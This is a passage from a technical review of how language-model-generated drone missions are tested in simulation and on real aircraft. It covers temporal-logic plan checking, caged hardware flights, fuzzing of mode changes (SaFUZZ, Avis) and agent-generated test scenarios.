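AeroEval more than doubles Gemini's success rate compared with the 42% baseline but adds almost nothing compared with the 92% baseline. One obstacle varied between AeroEval runs, which may have made the missions harder, and the two papers judged success differently. Neither paper discusses the gap between the baselines.

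AeroGen's 100% success rate comes from the strongest models in its tests, with five runs of each of the five missions. A perfect score in 25 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 87%, and five runs of a single mission give much weaker evidence.

The success criteria also explain part of the score. When a request fixed the waypoints and altitudes, the flight had to stay within 0.2 metres of the expected path. This tolerance is ten times stricter than that of AeroEval's comparator, but Astu and Simmhan note that the test mainly checks whether the model follows instructions and uses the functions correctly. When a request left the route open, the flight had to meet conditions such as covering the area, running the right image analysis and avoiding obstacles.

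The success rate across the five missions was 8% with only the fixed part of the prompt, 24% with descriptions of the drone and the site added, and 100% with the available services added as well. Delivery programs couldn't reliably avoid obstacles without the site description, and every mission failed when the prompt contained no examples.

AeroGen also solved all 20 navigation tasks on the first attempt, in five repetitions, without simulator feedback. Its default model was GPT-5.5, so both the model and the prompt differ from CLG's. Some of CLG's failures came from information missing from its prompt, such as the default take-off altitude. A fuller prompt and a newer model can therefore remove many of the errors that a repair loop is meant to fix. AeroGen's programs still need a check that the site description is accurate. If the description leaves out a building, the generator will plan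 a route through it and the judge will lack the information to detect the error.

### Checking the order of tasks with temporal logic

AeroEval's intent check shares a weakness with CLG's evaluator because, by default, the same model writes the code and judges it. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) uses a mathematical check instead. Its system plans missions for a ground robot on farms, not for a drone, but the plans contain similar steps: going to a place, taking a measurement and choosing the next action based on the result.

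Two instances of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, receive the farmer's request. One writes the plan, and the other, without seeing it, writes a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the formula can use X (in the next step), F (at some point) and U (one condition holds until another becomes true).

In one example, the robot must go to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature. Below 30°C it must take a CO₂ reading, and otherwise a thermal picture. The formula is:

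moveToNorthMostTree ∧ X(takeTempReading ∧ X((temp < 30 ∧ X takeCO2Reading) ∨ (temp ≥ 30 ∧ X takeThermalPic)))

The formula might itself be wrong, so a program called Spot generates sample sequences of events that satisfy it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (or a person) checks whether they match the request. If they don't, Claude rewrites the formula. Once the samples match, the model checker SPIN searches every possible course of the plan for one that violates the formula. If SPIN finds one, Claude rewrites the plan.

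This caught an ambiguity in a request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two readings taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the sample sequences from the first formula, and Claude then wrote a formula that matched the intended meaning.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 requests five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if the models agreed, SPIN verified the plan, and the plan matched what the user wanted. Eleven requests succeeded every time. The two hardest each succeeded in only two of five attempts, and both were vague, without exact numbers or positions.

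One clear advantage of SPIN over a judge that reads traces is that it covers both sides of every branch. When the drone finds the person in a simulated search, the trace doesn't show what the program would do if the drone found nobody. Testing that requires another simulation without a person in it.

But the formula can only refer to events and conditions that someone has named, and in this system those are mostly actions and sensor results. One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The plan would have taken the robot out of the field, even though the models' input included the field's dimensions. The farmer's request appears to be the one to plant 300 feet, skip a row and plant again, which is counted as a success in all five attempts.

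The restricted logic is only a small part of this problem. The system leaves out the operator "always" because no finite run can confirm that something holds forever. For a mission that ends, "stay inside the field until finished" would serve the same purpose, and the restricted logic can express it with U. But the system has no model of the robot's position that would let SPIN determine whether the condition holds.

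The earlier example's flight into the warehouse would pass this kind of check, because its take-off, waypoints and return come in the right order and the sequence doesn't include walls or heights. A trajectory judge could catch the collision from the trace and the site description, but it would be subject to the error rates measured above. The two methods would work well together, with temporal logic checking the order and branches and the simulated flight testing the geometry. Ordinary code would measure distances, altitudes and coverage from the trace more dependably than a language model.

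### Three flights with a real drone

Astu and colleagues also flew three of the accepted missions, a delivery, a farm survey, and a search for a person in a high-visibility vest, on a small consumer drone, the DJI Ryze Tello. They flew each mission once, in an open field with a radius of about 50 metres. All three succeeded without anyone having to intervene. The drone visited the planned waypoints in the delivery and the survey, and it found and followed the person in the search.

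An expert reviewed each program beforehand and supervised the flights, so the drone flew only programs that both AeroEval and the expert had approved. The group also shortened the routes because the Tello's battery doesn't last long.

The open field had no buildings to hit, so the delivery flight couldn't test the fault that caused eight of ten delivery runs to fail in the simulator. The Tello also runs its manufacturer's flight software, not the PX4 autopilot used in the simulator. The flights show that the mission logic can carry over to another drone, but they are a poor test of how well the simulator predicted the motion. They are also limited evidence about the logic, because three successes in three flights are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

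## DroneServer on real aircraft: what differed from the rehearsal

In the Tello flights, the drone ran a finished program that had already passed its checks. A language model can also command a drone live, choosing each command after seeing the result of the last one. Then no complete plan exists before take-off, and a rehearsal shows only what the model did on one occasion.

In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) flew real drones using DroneServer, a program that sits between the language model and the autopilot. DroneServer offers the model 98 tools, such as taking off or flying to a location. It checks each request against limits on altitude, speed and area, then passes permitted requests to the autopilot, either ArduPilot or PX4. They also used DroneServer for over 1,000 simulated flights, including a benchmark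 in which different models flew the same set of missions. They judged these flights from telemetry, the data an aircraft reports about itself.

### Flights inside a cage

The team has three quadcopters with the same frame, motors, battery and speed controllers. One runs ArduPilot without GPS and holds its position with lidar and optical flow in a 10-foot (3-metre) indoor cage. The other two use GPS, one running ArduPilot and the other PX4, and flew outdoors in a 20-foot (6-metre) netted cage in August 2026. On the main flight day, the server enforced a 3-metre ceiling, a speed limit of 2 metres per second and a geofence just inside the net. A safety pilot could override the model by radio at any time.

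Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, flew both GPS aircraft through the simplest benchmark mission, which was to take off, hover and land. The ArduPilot flight took ten tool calls and 26 seconds. Models from five companies then flew a task from outside the benchmark. Each had to take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move exactly 1 metre that way, land and disarm. All five completed it on both aircraft.

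In total, 25 of 27 scored trials passed. In both failures, the model stopped without completing the task, once after the server rejected an infeasible target and once after the aircraft's state had changed between the model's turns. Ramos Silva and Burke call the flights demonstrations and don't calculate a success rate from them. This is appropriate because the ten combinations of company and aircraft in the die-roll task took 20 attempts, and the score excludes eight attempts from the PX4 flight day. If all eight failed, the result would be 25 of 35.

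The cage also limited what the flights could test. The simulated missions included a square with 60-metre sides, a return from 60 metres away and a survey lasting more than ten minutes, none of which fits within the cage's 6 metres. A half-minute hover doesn't show whether the battery would last through a long mission, or what happens when the drone loses its signal far from the launch point. The team never flew the GPS-free drone far enough for its position estimate to drift seriously, and it tested no fixed-wing aircraft.

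### What changed on the real aircraft

In simulation, the team told the model that the aircraft was a simulator. For the hardware flights, they replaced that sentence in its instructions with a statement that the vehicle was real, that the server limited every command and that a safety pilot could take over. Claude Haiku 4.5 then ran a health check before take-off that it had left out in simulation. The extra check is welcome, but it means the rehearsal tested a different series of commands from the one used in flight. The new wording may have caused the change, or it may have been chance, since a model can choose different commands when it receives the same prompt twice. Running both versions of the instructions many times in the simulator and counting the health checks would show whether the wording made the difference.

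Another change came from PX4, which, according to its documentation, disarms by default if the drone hasn't taken off within ten seconds of arming. The owner can adjust this limit. On the PX4 aircraft, one model turn plus one tool call took at least 4.6 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds on the ArduPilot aircraft. At that pace, a model that arms the drone can make one check and still take off after about 9.2 seconds, but a second check would take it past the limit. During the day, the operator rewrote the instructions around the die-roll task to suit the conditions, and one version explained the ten-second limit to the model.

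DeepSeek v4-pro, a model that reasons at length before it acts, needed five attempts at the die-roll task. Three failed on the ArduPilot aircraft, which overheated and left only a short time for launching. In one of them, the model sent the correct movement command 0.67 seconds after the drone had landed by itself. On the fourth attempt, with PX4, a watchdog program cancelled the launch because the drone was still on the ground after 40 seconds. The score of 25 out of 27 includes only two failures, so it must leave out some failed attempts. The model had no scored simulated flights because the service providing access to it had refused the team's requests during the benchmark. A rehearsal would have revealed the model's slowness, but the consequences would have appeared only if the simulated drone could overheat too.

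The models also missed the requested hover time by more than 2 seconds in all nine real hover flights. When the prompt only asked for about ten seconds, the hovers lasted 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. When it told the model to keep reading telemetry until the time had passed, they lasted 1.5 to 8.3 times as long as requested, and the longest lasted 41.3 seconds instead of five.

The models have no clock and no command for waiting, so they can only pass time by making more tool calls. A position reading takes about 0.13 seconds on the ArduPilot aircraft and 1.13 seconds on the PX4 aircraft, so the same number of readings produces hovers of different lengths. The underlying problem had already appeared in simulation, where only 26 of 110 hovers were within 2 seconds of the target duration. All 110 passed because the scoring didn't check duration.

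The real drones had altitude errors that had not appeared in simulation. Nearby electronics had warmed the ArduPilot drone's barometer by about 10°C. At take-off, air from the rotors cooled it, and the altitude reading rose by 0.5 to 0.9 metres for each degree. The autopilot responded by descending, while the displayed altitude stayed steady. Two degrees of cooling would put the drone 1 to 1.8 metres too low, a large error under a 3-metre ceiling. The PX4 drone's altitude estimate drifted while the drone waited on the ground. An oracle that relies on the aircraft's own telemetry would miss both errors. A simulation would expose them only if it included a warm barometer or a drifting estimate.

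### Why the flown plan can differ from the validated one

The differences have five main causes, and several can affect the same flight:

- The model is sampled again. It chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different commands. Iannoli, Gigli and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, isolate this effect by simulating each mission ten times from identical starting conditions, so that only the model's output varies. In the die-roll task, a fair die gives a single rehearsal a one-in-four chance of matching the direction of the real flight. Even ten rehearsals would all miss that direction 5.6% of the time.
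- Live commands depend on live readings. In the ArduPilot forum thread *Mid-Flight LOITER in MAVProxy*, a simulated drone accepts a command to loiter, then descends and hits the ground. A reply explains that loiter mode takes its throttle setting from the radio controller, and that without one the autopilot reads the throttle as being at its minimum. With a real controller and a centred stick, the same command would hold the drone's altitude.
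- Firmware or parameters differ. DroneServer uses a software library whose documentation gives the remaining battery charge as a fraction, but with one ArduPilot version the library returned a percentage. A rule to return home at 0.25 would never trigger, because a battery at 20% would read as 20. The team found this and corrected for it.
- Someone rescales the mission. Astu and colleagues shortened the Tello's routes, and DroneServer's simulated hover at 20 metres could not fit under a 3-metre ceiling. Shortening a route doesn't shrink the sensor errors or the tolerances of the test. DroneServer's simulated benchmark counts a drone as having arrived when it is within 20 metres of its target, and any flight inside a 6-metre cage would pass that check.
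- Someone edits the plan after the check. The verdict applies only to the old version. An edit as small as the wrong altitude frame in the warehouse mission is enough to cause a crash.

### COLA's simulated and live flights

In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan tested a system called COLA in simulation and then on three real drones that take off vertically and cruise on wings. COLA uses OpenAI's GPT-4o both as a mission supervisor, which divides a search area among the drones, and as a separate agent for each drone. The models turn messages into function calls, and ArduPilot flies the aircraft.

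In simulation, the system divided up the search and reassigned waypoints when a drone had to return early or its battery ran down. Ludwig and colleagues don't report the number of simulated trials or their success rate, so we can't compare them numerically with the real flights. But they do describe each of the four live flights, all of which used all three drones.

In the first flight, wind made one drone miss its final waypoint. Reaching that waypoint was supposed to trigger the return, so the drone didn't turn back and a person had to take over. In the second flight, the supervisor refused to take control from the human pilots because it judged the safety conditions were not met. The team suspected an error in the reported altitude and changed the code, but the supervisor refused again in the third flight. The fourth flight succeeded after the team changed the safety instructions in the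 prompt.

Only the fourth flight fully met the paper's criteria for success, which require every drone to return without a pilot's intervention. The paper still counts the first flight as a success with one exception.

The refusals happened at a point where the rehearsal differed from the real flight. In simulation the drones took off by themselves, while in the live flights human pilots launched them and handed over control in the air. A closer rehearsal would have started with the drones airborne under a pilot's control and used altitude readings like those from the real aircraft.

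The prompt change also shows the risk of editing a system after testing it. The change may have stopped the supervisor from raising a false alarm, or it may have made the supervisor ignore a real problem with the altitude data. One successful flight isn't enough to tell which. A better test would be to replay the readings from the second and third flights with the new prompt, along with some readings that really were unsafe.

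### Frozen plans and live commands

The simplest way to guard against a plan changing after its rehearsal is to save the rehearsed plan and calculate its hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anything in the file changes. Before the real flight, the operator uploads the plan to the drone, downloads it again, recalculates the hash and launches only if the two hashes match.

MAVLink supports this by letting the operator download flight plans, geofences and safe return points separately. ArduPilot's mission list also contains a placeholder for the home position, which changes with the launch point and so has to be left out of the hash. A built-in check would be more convenient. MAVLink's *Dialect*, a page of draft messages, includes a message that carries a checksum of the plan on the vehicle, but it is marked as work in progress and unsuitable for production use.

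The comparison below assumes that nobody edits the plan, program or prompt after the rehearsal.

| Method | What stays the same | What can still differ | Response to a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen waypoint list | Commands, coordinates and altitude settings | Launch point, wind, sensor readings, autopilot parameters | Autopilot failsafes |
| Frozen program | The code | The branches it takes, and all the conditions of a real flight | Failsafes and responses written into the code |
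| Live commands | The prompt, the available tools and the server's limits | The commands themselves, and all the conditions of a real flight | Failsafes and new decisions by the model |

A mission can carry over well from simulation to a real aircraft when the plan and settings stay the same. *ROScopter* (2026) describes an autopilot that flew the same waypoint mission in simulation and on a real quadcopter, without a language model. The parameters were identical, and the two paths matched closely even though the real flight had mild wind and the simulation had none. The developers had tuned the controls in simulation and needed only minor adjustments for the real aircraft. The comparison covers only one simple mission.

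But a matching hash doesn't make a plan safe. The faulty warehouse plan would keep the same hash even as the drone flew into the wall. A frozen plan can also send the drone to a different altitude if the launch point changes, because relative altitudes are measured from the home position. Ramos Silva and Burke report five cases in their own code where mixed-up altitude frames turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. In one, the reference height had moved because the autopilot resets it to wherever the drone last armed. The operator therefore also has to check the home position, the parameters and the firmware version before launch.

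Live commanding trades a fixed sequence for flexibility. In one die-roll flight, a script failed to disarm the ArduPilot drone between two phases, so the model took over a drone that was already armed and at low altitude. When the system rejected its take-off command, the model checked the flight mode and used a relative movement to climb instead. In COLA's fourth flight, the operator unexpectedly asked for one drone to return early and another to take over its waypoints, and the agents did so. A frozen plan would have needed a prepared response to either situation.

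A rehearsal of a frozen waypoint list tests the exact commands that the drone will receive. When the model commands the drone live, each rehearsal is only one sample of the model's behaviour, so the operator needs many rehearsals with different readings and delays. Limits such as a maximum altitude or a geofence are easier to test because they apply whichever commands the model chooses.

DroneServer can also store a waypoint plan on the autopilot, so that the model only monitors the flight. In simulation, one stored survey continued for about four minutes after the team shut down the program that had started it. When a model supervised the surveys, only three of nine passed. These results aren't directly comparable, because a script rather than a model had started the survey that kept flying. The scored hardware flights all used live commands, so they don't test whether stored plans would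 have done better on the real aircraft.

An operator could combine the two methods by letting the model propose a change during the flight, rehearsing the new plan on the ground and uploading it only if it passes. The drone would have to wait in the air during the rehearsal. A small drone could stay up for AeroEval's quickest runs, which take about two minutes, but would have to land before the slowest ones finished.

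## SaFUZZ: faults found by fuzzing and retried outdoors

A simulated mission that runs uninterrupted from take-off to landing does not test how the software handles interruptions, such as the pilot requesting control, the drone crossing a geofence, or a failsafe triggering a return home. The software's response can depend on whether the interruption comes one second after take-off begins or six.

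Fuzzing is a way to search for such faults. A fuzzer generates a large number of unusual inputs, runs the software on each one and watches for crashes or other wrong behaviour. Many fuzzers randomly change the raw bytes of a file or message. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, describe a tool called SaFUZZ, which varies whole events and their timing during a simulated mission. (Yang, Inani and colleagues' *SAFuzz* (2026) is a different tool, for fuzzing code that language models have written.)

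Researchers at the universities of Notre Dame and Innsbruck tested SaFUZZ on Drone Response, their own system for flying search-and-rescue missions with several drones. No language model plans or flies these missions, but the experiment is relevant because a plan generated by a language model also relies on flight software that must handle interruptions.

### Two layers that must agree

PX4 is always in one flight mode, which determines whose commands it follows. As PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* explains, in Offboard mode it follows positions, speeds or attitudes sent by an outside program, and in Land mode it lands immediately. In Position mode the pilot has control, and the drone hovers when the sticks are centred. The pilot also has control in Stabilized mode, which keeps the drone level but doesn't hold its position or height.

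On top of these modes, Drone Response has 28 states of its own, such as taking off, flying to a waypoint and hovering. On a normal leg, Drone Response is in its "fly to waypoint" state and PX4 is in Offboard mode. If the pilot flips a switch to take over, PX4 has to change mode, and Drone Response has to detect the change and stop steering.

Both layers can also have failsafes for the same problem. A developer might set Drone Response to react after 20 seconds without a signal and PX4 after 60. A 10-second dropout would then trigger neither failsafe, a 30-second one would trigger only Drone Response's, and one longer than 60 seconds could trigger both.

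Offboard mode has time limits too. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode*, the outside program must send commands at least twice a second, and must do so for a full second before PX4 will enter the mode. If the commands fall below that rate or stop, PX4 leaves Offboard mode after a timeout and lands or takes another failsafe action. A generated program that pauses for several seconds to wait for a language model would lose control of the drone unless something else kept sending commands.

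A mode change can be dangerous even when PX4 carries it out correctly. In *HIFuzz* (2023), Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues describe a test flight in which one of their drones crossed a geofence and switched to Stabilized mode. The pilot, who was only supervising, had left the throttle slightly above neutral. The drone flew off and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), above the legal limit of 400 feet (122 metres).

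### From a flight state to a verdict

The group wrote three specifications for SaFUZZ, each listing the states, events, delays and disturbances to combine. One covers a pilot taking control in any of five flight states. Another covers commands to hold position, land or return to launch, with disturbances such as GPS noise. In the third, the drone crosses a geofence and the pilot then changes the mode. SaFUZZ flies a fixed route for each specification, while other tools search for difficult obstacle layouts.

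For one test, SaFUZZ might choose hovering in Offboard mode as the state and a request for Position mode as the event. It then picks a random delay from a short (50 to 200 milliseconds), medium (200 to 600) or long (600 to 1,200) band, as defined in the specification printed in the paper.

The simulated drone starts its mission in Gazebo. When it first hovers, SaFUZZ waits for the delay to pass, then sends a message that imitates one from the pilot's radio controller. It records the trace and resets the whole simulation before the next test.

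The test oracle is a decision tree that uses the trace to label each test invalid, passed or failed. A test is invalid if the drone never reached the chosen state or had already left it when the event arrived. A valid test passes if the drone entered the right mode and behaved accordingly, and fails otherwise.

In this example, the drone should stop its mission and keep hovering. It fails if it ignores the pilot, even if it completes every waypoint perfectly. CLG's evaluator compares a flight with the operator's original request, and that comparison would give no grounds for rejecting this flight.

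The tree has to include PX4's own rules, because PX4 does not enter some modes until conditions such as a GPS lock are met. An ignored request to change modes is therefore not always a fault. Building the tree took about six hours, and correcting it took another one or two hours.

### The fault during take-off

In one of the faults, the pilot asks for Position mode while the drone is taking off, and the drone carries on as if nothing had happened. Chambers and colleagues repeated this test 20 times in each of three delay bands, which were much wider than those in the printed specification:

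| Delay after take-off begins | Runs in which the drone ignored the pilot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

Without a request from the pilot, take-off never failed, so an undisturbed rehearsal would not have revealed the problem.

The 65% had a consistent cause, the timing of the request. Drone Response begins a normal take-off with PX4 in Stabilized mode and switches it to Offboard mode a little later. The team had not known that requests arriving before this switch always failed and later ones always worked.

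The 65% failure rate also gives a rough estimate of when the switch happens. If the delays were spread evenly between 1 and 5 seconds and the switch always came at the same moment, it would be about 3.6 seconds after take-off begins. With only 20 runs, anything from about 2.6 to 4.4 seconds is plausible.

This fault was much less common in the main experiment than it should have been. Only ten of the 3,600 tests produced from the first specification failed for any reason. The specification had five states and four pilot inputs, so if SaFUZZ chose evenly among the combinations, about 180 tests requested Position mode during take-off. Nearly all of those should have failed, because their delays were at most 1.2 seconds.

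The paper doesn't discuss this difference. One likely explanation is that the specification pairs take-off with Offboard mode, in which the request works. In most tests, the timer would then have started only after the dangerous phase ended. If so, SaFUZZ nearly missed the fault because the specification left out the mode in which a take-off begins.

### How many faults the tests found

The three specifications produced 11,160 tests, which took 248 hours on one computer, an average of 80 seconds per test. Of these, 77 (0.7%) failed. The paper doesn't report how many tests were invalid, so the failure rate among valid tests is unknown. Even that rate would not predict how often real flights fail, because the group deliberately chose events likely to cause trouble.

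SaFUZZ groups similar failures and selects the most typical and most unusual run from each group. It then tests variations of those runs and draws a fault tree, a diagram of the smallest combination of conditions that produces the failure. For the take-off fault, these conditions are the take-off state, Stabilized mode and a request for Position mode.

This reduced the 77 failing runs to 11 cases. The paper's first author and Drone Response's lead software architect examined the fault trees and flight logs and concluded that eight were real faults. Seven involved changes of state or mode in Drone Response, and one was a problem in PX4.

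The other three were errors in the oracle. On multicopters, PX4 treats its automatic hold mode as Position mode, and moving the throttle can also trigger Position mode. The decision tree didn't account for this, so it marked correct flights as failures. The group corrected the tree.

People found these mistakes by examining the failed cases. The paper reports no similar review of the flights that passed, so the oracle's false-acceptance rate is unknown.

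The group also compared the results with the developers' records. SaFUZZ tested a copy of Drone Response frozen in January 2024, while the developers kept working on the main version until July 2025. They made 889 commits (recorded changes to the code) in those 18 months. A script found 147 that mentioned a flight mode or state, and four of these fixed faults of this kind. The group then searched the developers' issue reports and asked the architect to compare everything with SaFUZZ's findings.

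The developers had found only one of the eight faults, in which a hovering drone ignored a command to land. They had missed the other seven despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The search could have missed fixes whose descriptions didn't name a mode or state, although the architect's knowledge of the project makes this less likely. The paper doesn't report whether those seven faults were still present in the July 2025 version.

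### Trying the faults on a real drone

The group then tried to reproduce six of the eight faults outdoors with a six-rotor drone. The group used the frozen version of Drone Response and the same version of PX4 as in the simulator, and changed only the missions' coordinates. It reproduced four of the six faults.

| Fault in the simulator | Result outdoors |
|---|---|
| The drone ignores a land command while hovering | Reproduced: it started to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
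| The drone ignores the pilot's request for control during take-off | Reproduced: it took off without handing over control |
| The drone switches back and forth between Offboard and Land modes | Reproduced: it nearly crashed, and the pilot had to save it |
| The drone ignores a return-to-launch command during take-off | Reproduced: afterwards, the team couldn't disarm it until they had flown another take-off by hand |
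| After a geofence sends the drone home, it ignores the pilot until it has landed | Not reproduced |
| After a geofence warning, the drone ignores the pilot | Not reproduced: it responded immediately |
| GPS noise makes the drone switch back and forth between landing and take-off | Not tried |
| PX4 doesn't disarm after landing in Stabilized mode | Not tried |

The group couldn't try the GPS-noise fault because it had no practical way to control the conditions that cause the noise, such as satellite positions. It left out the PX4 fault because landing in Stabilized mode could have crashed the drone.

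Both faults that did not reproduce outdoors involved a geofence, followed by a failsafe return in one case and a warning in the other. Chambers and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and flight to poor simulation of the geofence. Outdoors, the drone often registered a breach earlier than they expected, and did so inconsistently. Their explanation is plausible, but the third fault from the geofence specification, switching between Offboard and Land modes, did reproduce.

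The difference might also come from timing. In the simulator, a program could send the pilot's request within a fraction of a second. Outdoors, one person watched a screen and told the pilot when the drone had reached the right state, and the pilot moved a switch. This probably took a second or more, and at least one of the two geofence faults had appeared when the request came immediately after the breach. The group could distinguish the two explanations by measuring the delays in the outdoor logs and repeating the simulated tests with those delays. If the faults still appeared, timing would not explain the difference.

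Six faults is also a small sample. Reproducing four of them is compatible with a true reproduction rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The paper gives one result per fault and doesn't mention repeated flights. One flight isn't enough to rule out a fault that depends on timing. In the medium delay band, a single test would have missed the take-off fault 35% of the time.

The outdoor results also make the comparison with the developers less one-sided. If the two geofence faults exist only in the simulator, the developers could not have found them in real flights. They had found one of the four faults that reproduced outdoors.

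### Faults that the simulator never showed

The outdoor tests started from faults that had already appeared in simulation, so they couldn't measure how many real faults the simulator misses. In the group's earlier HIFuzz paper, Chambers and colleagues describe a take-off fault that affected their drones for several months but never appeared in the simulator. It occurred in about one in seven real take-offs. At that rate, a team would need 20 real take-offs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

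They also report a near-crash in August 2023 that resembles the warehouse example. Their missions gave altitudes relative to sea level, and the drone's flight controller had an incorrect altitude reading. On the way home, the drone flew to a waypoint so close to the ground that the pilot had to take over. The fault was in the altitude reading rather than in the plan, as it had been in the warehouse mission, and DroneServer's simulated flights had missed this kind of error.

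HIFuzz adds a step between full simulation and real flight. The group first ran 700 tests with a program imitating the pilot, then selected 29 for people to repeat in the simulator with a real radio controller. They judged 19 of the 29 to be problematic. In three tests, the pilot used the switch that is supposed to stop the motors. One drone landed at once, another returned to its launch point, and in the third test the autopilot counteracted the pilot's commands until the drone crashed.

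This step also helped explain why pilots made mistakes. PX4 requires the throttle to be fully down when the drone is armed, but a pilot who takes over in the air needs it near the middle. Pilots therefore had to move it during take-off, often while supervising several drones, and they often left it slightly out of place. The group changed the take-off procedure so the throttle could stay in the middle throughout.

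### Short windows around mode changes

A separate group at Ohio State University found that many failures occur around the time the autopilot changes mode. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested PX4 and ArduPilot without a language model, switching off sensors during short simulated flights. Their tool, also called Avis, concentrates on these mode changes.

One ArduPilot fault that Avis found occurs when the motion sensors fail less than 2 metres above the ground, at the end of a landing. The autopilot stops landing and tries to fly home by GPS, which is too imprecise for large height changes so close to the ground, and the drone crashes. The same response would be safe at a normal altitude. The landing takes less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Avis found the fault in one hour, while Taylor and colleagues calculate that a program choosing failures at random would need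 nearly ten hours to be 98% sure of finding it.

In two hours of testing per mission, Avis found 165 unsafe situations and random testing found five. Avis found 84 of its 165 during take-off or landing, where random testing found none. The count partly reflects where Avis looked. Avis traced its results to ten previously unknown faults, but the autopilots' developers had confirmed only two of them when the paper appeared.

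### Rehearsing a generated mission at more than one moment

A generated plan that passes one simulation in which nobody intervenes has been tested at only one timing. The operator still doesn't know what happens if, for example, the pilot asks for control two seconds into the take-off.

Testing more moments takes hours rather than weeks. For example, five flight states, four events and three delay bands make 60 combinations, or 180 flights with three runs each. At SaFUZZ's average of 80 seconds per test, they would take four hours. Three runs would have about a 96% chance of catching a fault that appears 65% of the time, as the take-off fault did in the medium band. But if a fault occurs during only 5% of the period being tested, the chance falls to 14%. Concentrating the tests around mode changes, as Avis does, therefore makes more sense than spreading them evenly over the flight.

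The operator may not have to repeat all of this for every plan, because SaFUZZ found faults in Drone Response and PX4, not in the individual missions. If a language model only writes a list of waypoints, the same flight software carries out every list, so the operator can fuzz that software once and repeat the tests when it changes. Each new list still needs a rehearsal to check the route, and a new geofence close to the route would need its own tests.

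A generated program needs more testing because it can react to the interruption. For example, a language model might write a loop that switches the drone back to Offboard mode whenever the drone is in any other mode. In an uninterrupted simulation, the loop would do nothing after take-off, but if the pilot took over during a real flight, it would immediately try to take back control. To find this fault, the operator has to interrupt that particular program in the simulator, and the oracle has to check that the pilot keeps control.

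## AutoSimTest and obstacle search: generating hard test scenarios

SaFUZZ varied the timing of events while the drone flew a fixed route. A mission's success also depends on its surroundings, and an operator who builds a test scene by hand will mostly include hazards they have already thought of. A language model can suggest others by describing weather, terrain and obstacles, or a search program can move obstacles around in the simulator until the drone flies dangerously close to one.

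### How AutoSimTest writes a test

*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, a system of four agents, each a language model with its own prompt and task. The researchers used Phi-3, a family of small open models that Microsoft released in 2024.

A developer starts with a request, such as to test whether a drone can track a missing person. The scenario agent searches a database of 205 real drone incidents, taken from British accident investigators, NASA's reporting system and Wikipedia, and adds the relevant ones to its prompt. It then writes a blueprint that describes the environment, the mission and the properties to test. In the missing-person example, the blueprint includes a dense forest with fog and light rain, a search pattern, and measures such as how accurately the drone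 identifies its target. A person checks the blueprint and can ask for changes.

The environment agent turns the first part of the blueprint into a settings file for the simulator, and the mission agent turns the second part into a mission file for the drone. A validator then checks both files against fixed rules, including limits of 400 feet (122 metres) on altitude and 50 miles per hour (22 metres per second) on wind speed. If the mission agent writes an altitude of 500 feet, the validator returns the error and the agent rewrites the file. Developers can add their own rules, such as a maximum distance to a delivery address.

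After the flight, the analytics agent chooses which of the hundreds of logged values to examine, using descriptions from the autopilot's source code and documentation. It plots those values, and a model that can read images writes a report from the plots. Developers can also ask the agent their own questions about the log.

Like an ordinary program check, the validator would accept the faulty warehouse plan. None of the published rules compares the route with the buildings or checks that every hazard in the blueprint appears in the simulator's settings.

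### Twenty-five scenarios and seven sensor failures

Duvvuru and colleagues first generated a surveillance mission over New York, with buildings, power lines and a wind of 15 metres per second. The generated files ran unchanged on PX4 with AirSim and on ArduPilot with its own simulator. But ArduPilot's simulator has no detailed 3D scene by itself, so the buildings and power lines were probably missing from the ArduPilot flight. The AirSim file sets a wind speed but does not include the eddies around buildings, which a separate tool, DroneWiS, simulates.

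The group then generated five scenarios for each of five uses: search and rescue, farming, environmental monitoring, surveillance and delivery. All 25 mission files and all 25 AirSim files passed the validator. The mission files were for hypothetical drones, each defined only by the file format it accepts, so the result shows that the agents can write well-formed files but doesn't show that a drone could fly the missions.

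Two of the paper's authors rated all 25 scenarios as relevant and useful. The paper reports this as a perfect Cohen's kappa of 1. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is undefined here because both raters always answered "yes", so the observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. The raters' comments are more informative. They found that many scenarios had a "similar flavor". For example, flying through a flooded area and flying through smoke both mainly tested whether the drone could avoid obstacles.

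The group injected a different sensor failure into each of seven simulated PX4 flights, and the analytics agent recognised all seven. For the barometer failure, it pointed to a sudden jump in altitude about 150 seconds into the flight. In two other cases, the log already contained a strong hint, such as a low-battery failsafe. The test included no healthy flights, so an agent that always reported something suspicious could have scored just as well. The paper reports no new faults in PX4 or ArduPilot.

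Four drone developers from the group's network tried the system in interviews of about an hour. They liked the automatic plots, which gave them a place to start in a long log. When one asked whether the satellite count had been low, the agent plotted it along with a count of lost messages, which the developer hadn't asked for but found interesting.

The three people who tried the scenario agent found its scenarios detailed and realistic but said current simulators couldn't run them directly. Duvvuru and colleagues had the same problem when one of their blueprints called for a person drowning in a river, because AirSim couldn't simulate the person's movements. A developer who reads only the blueprint might think the drone had passed a test that was never run.

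### Searching for a close pass

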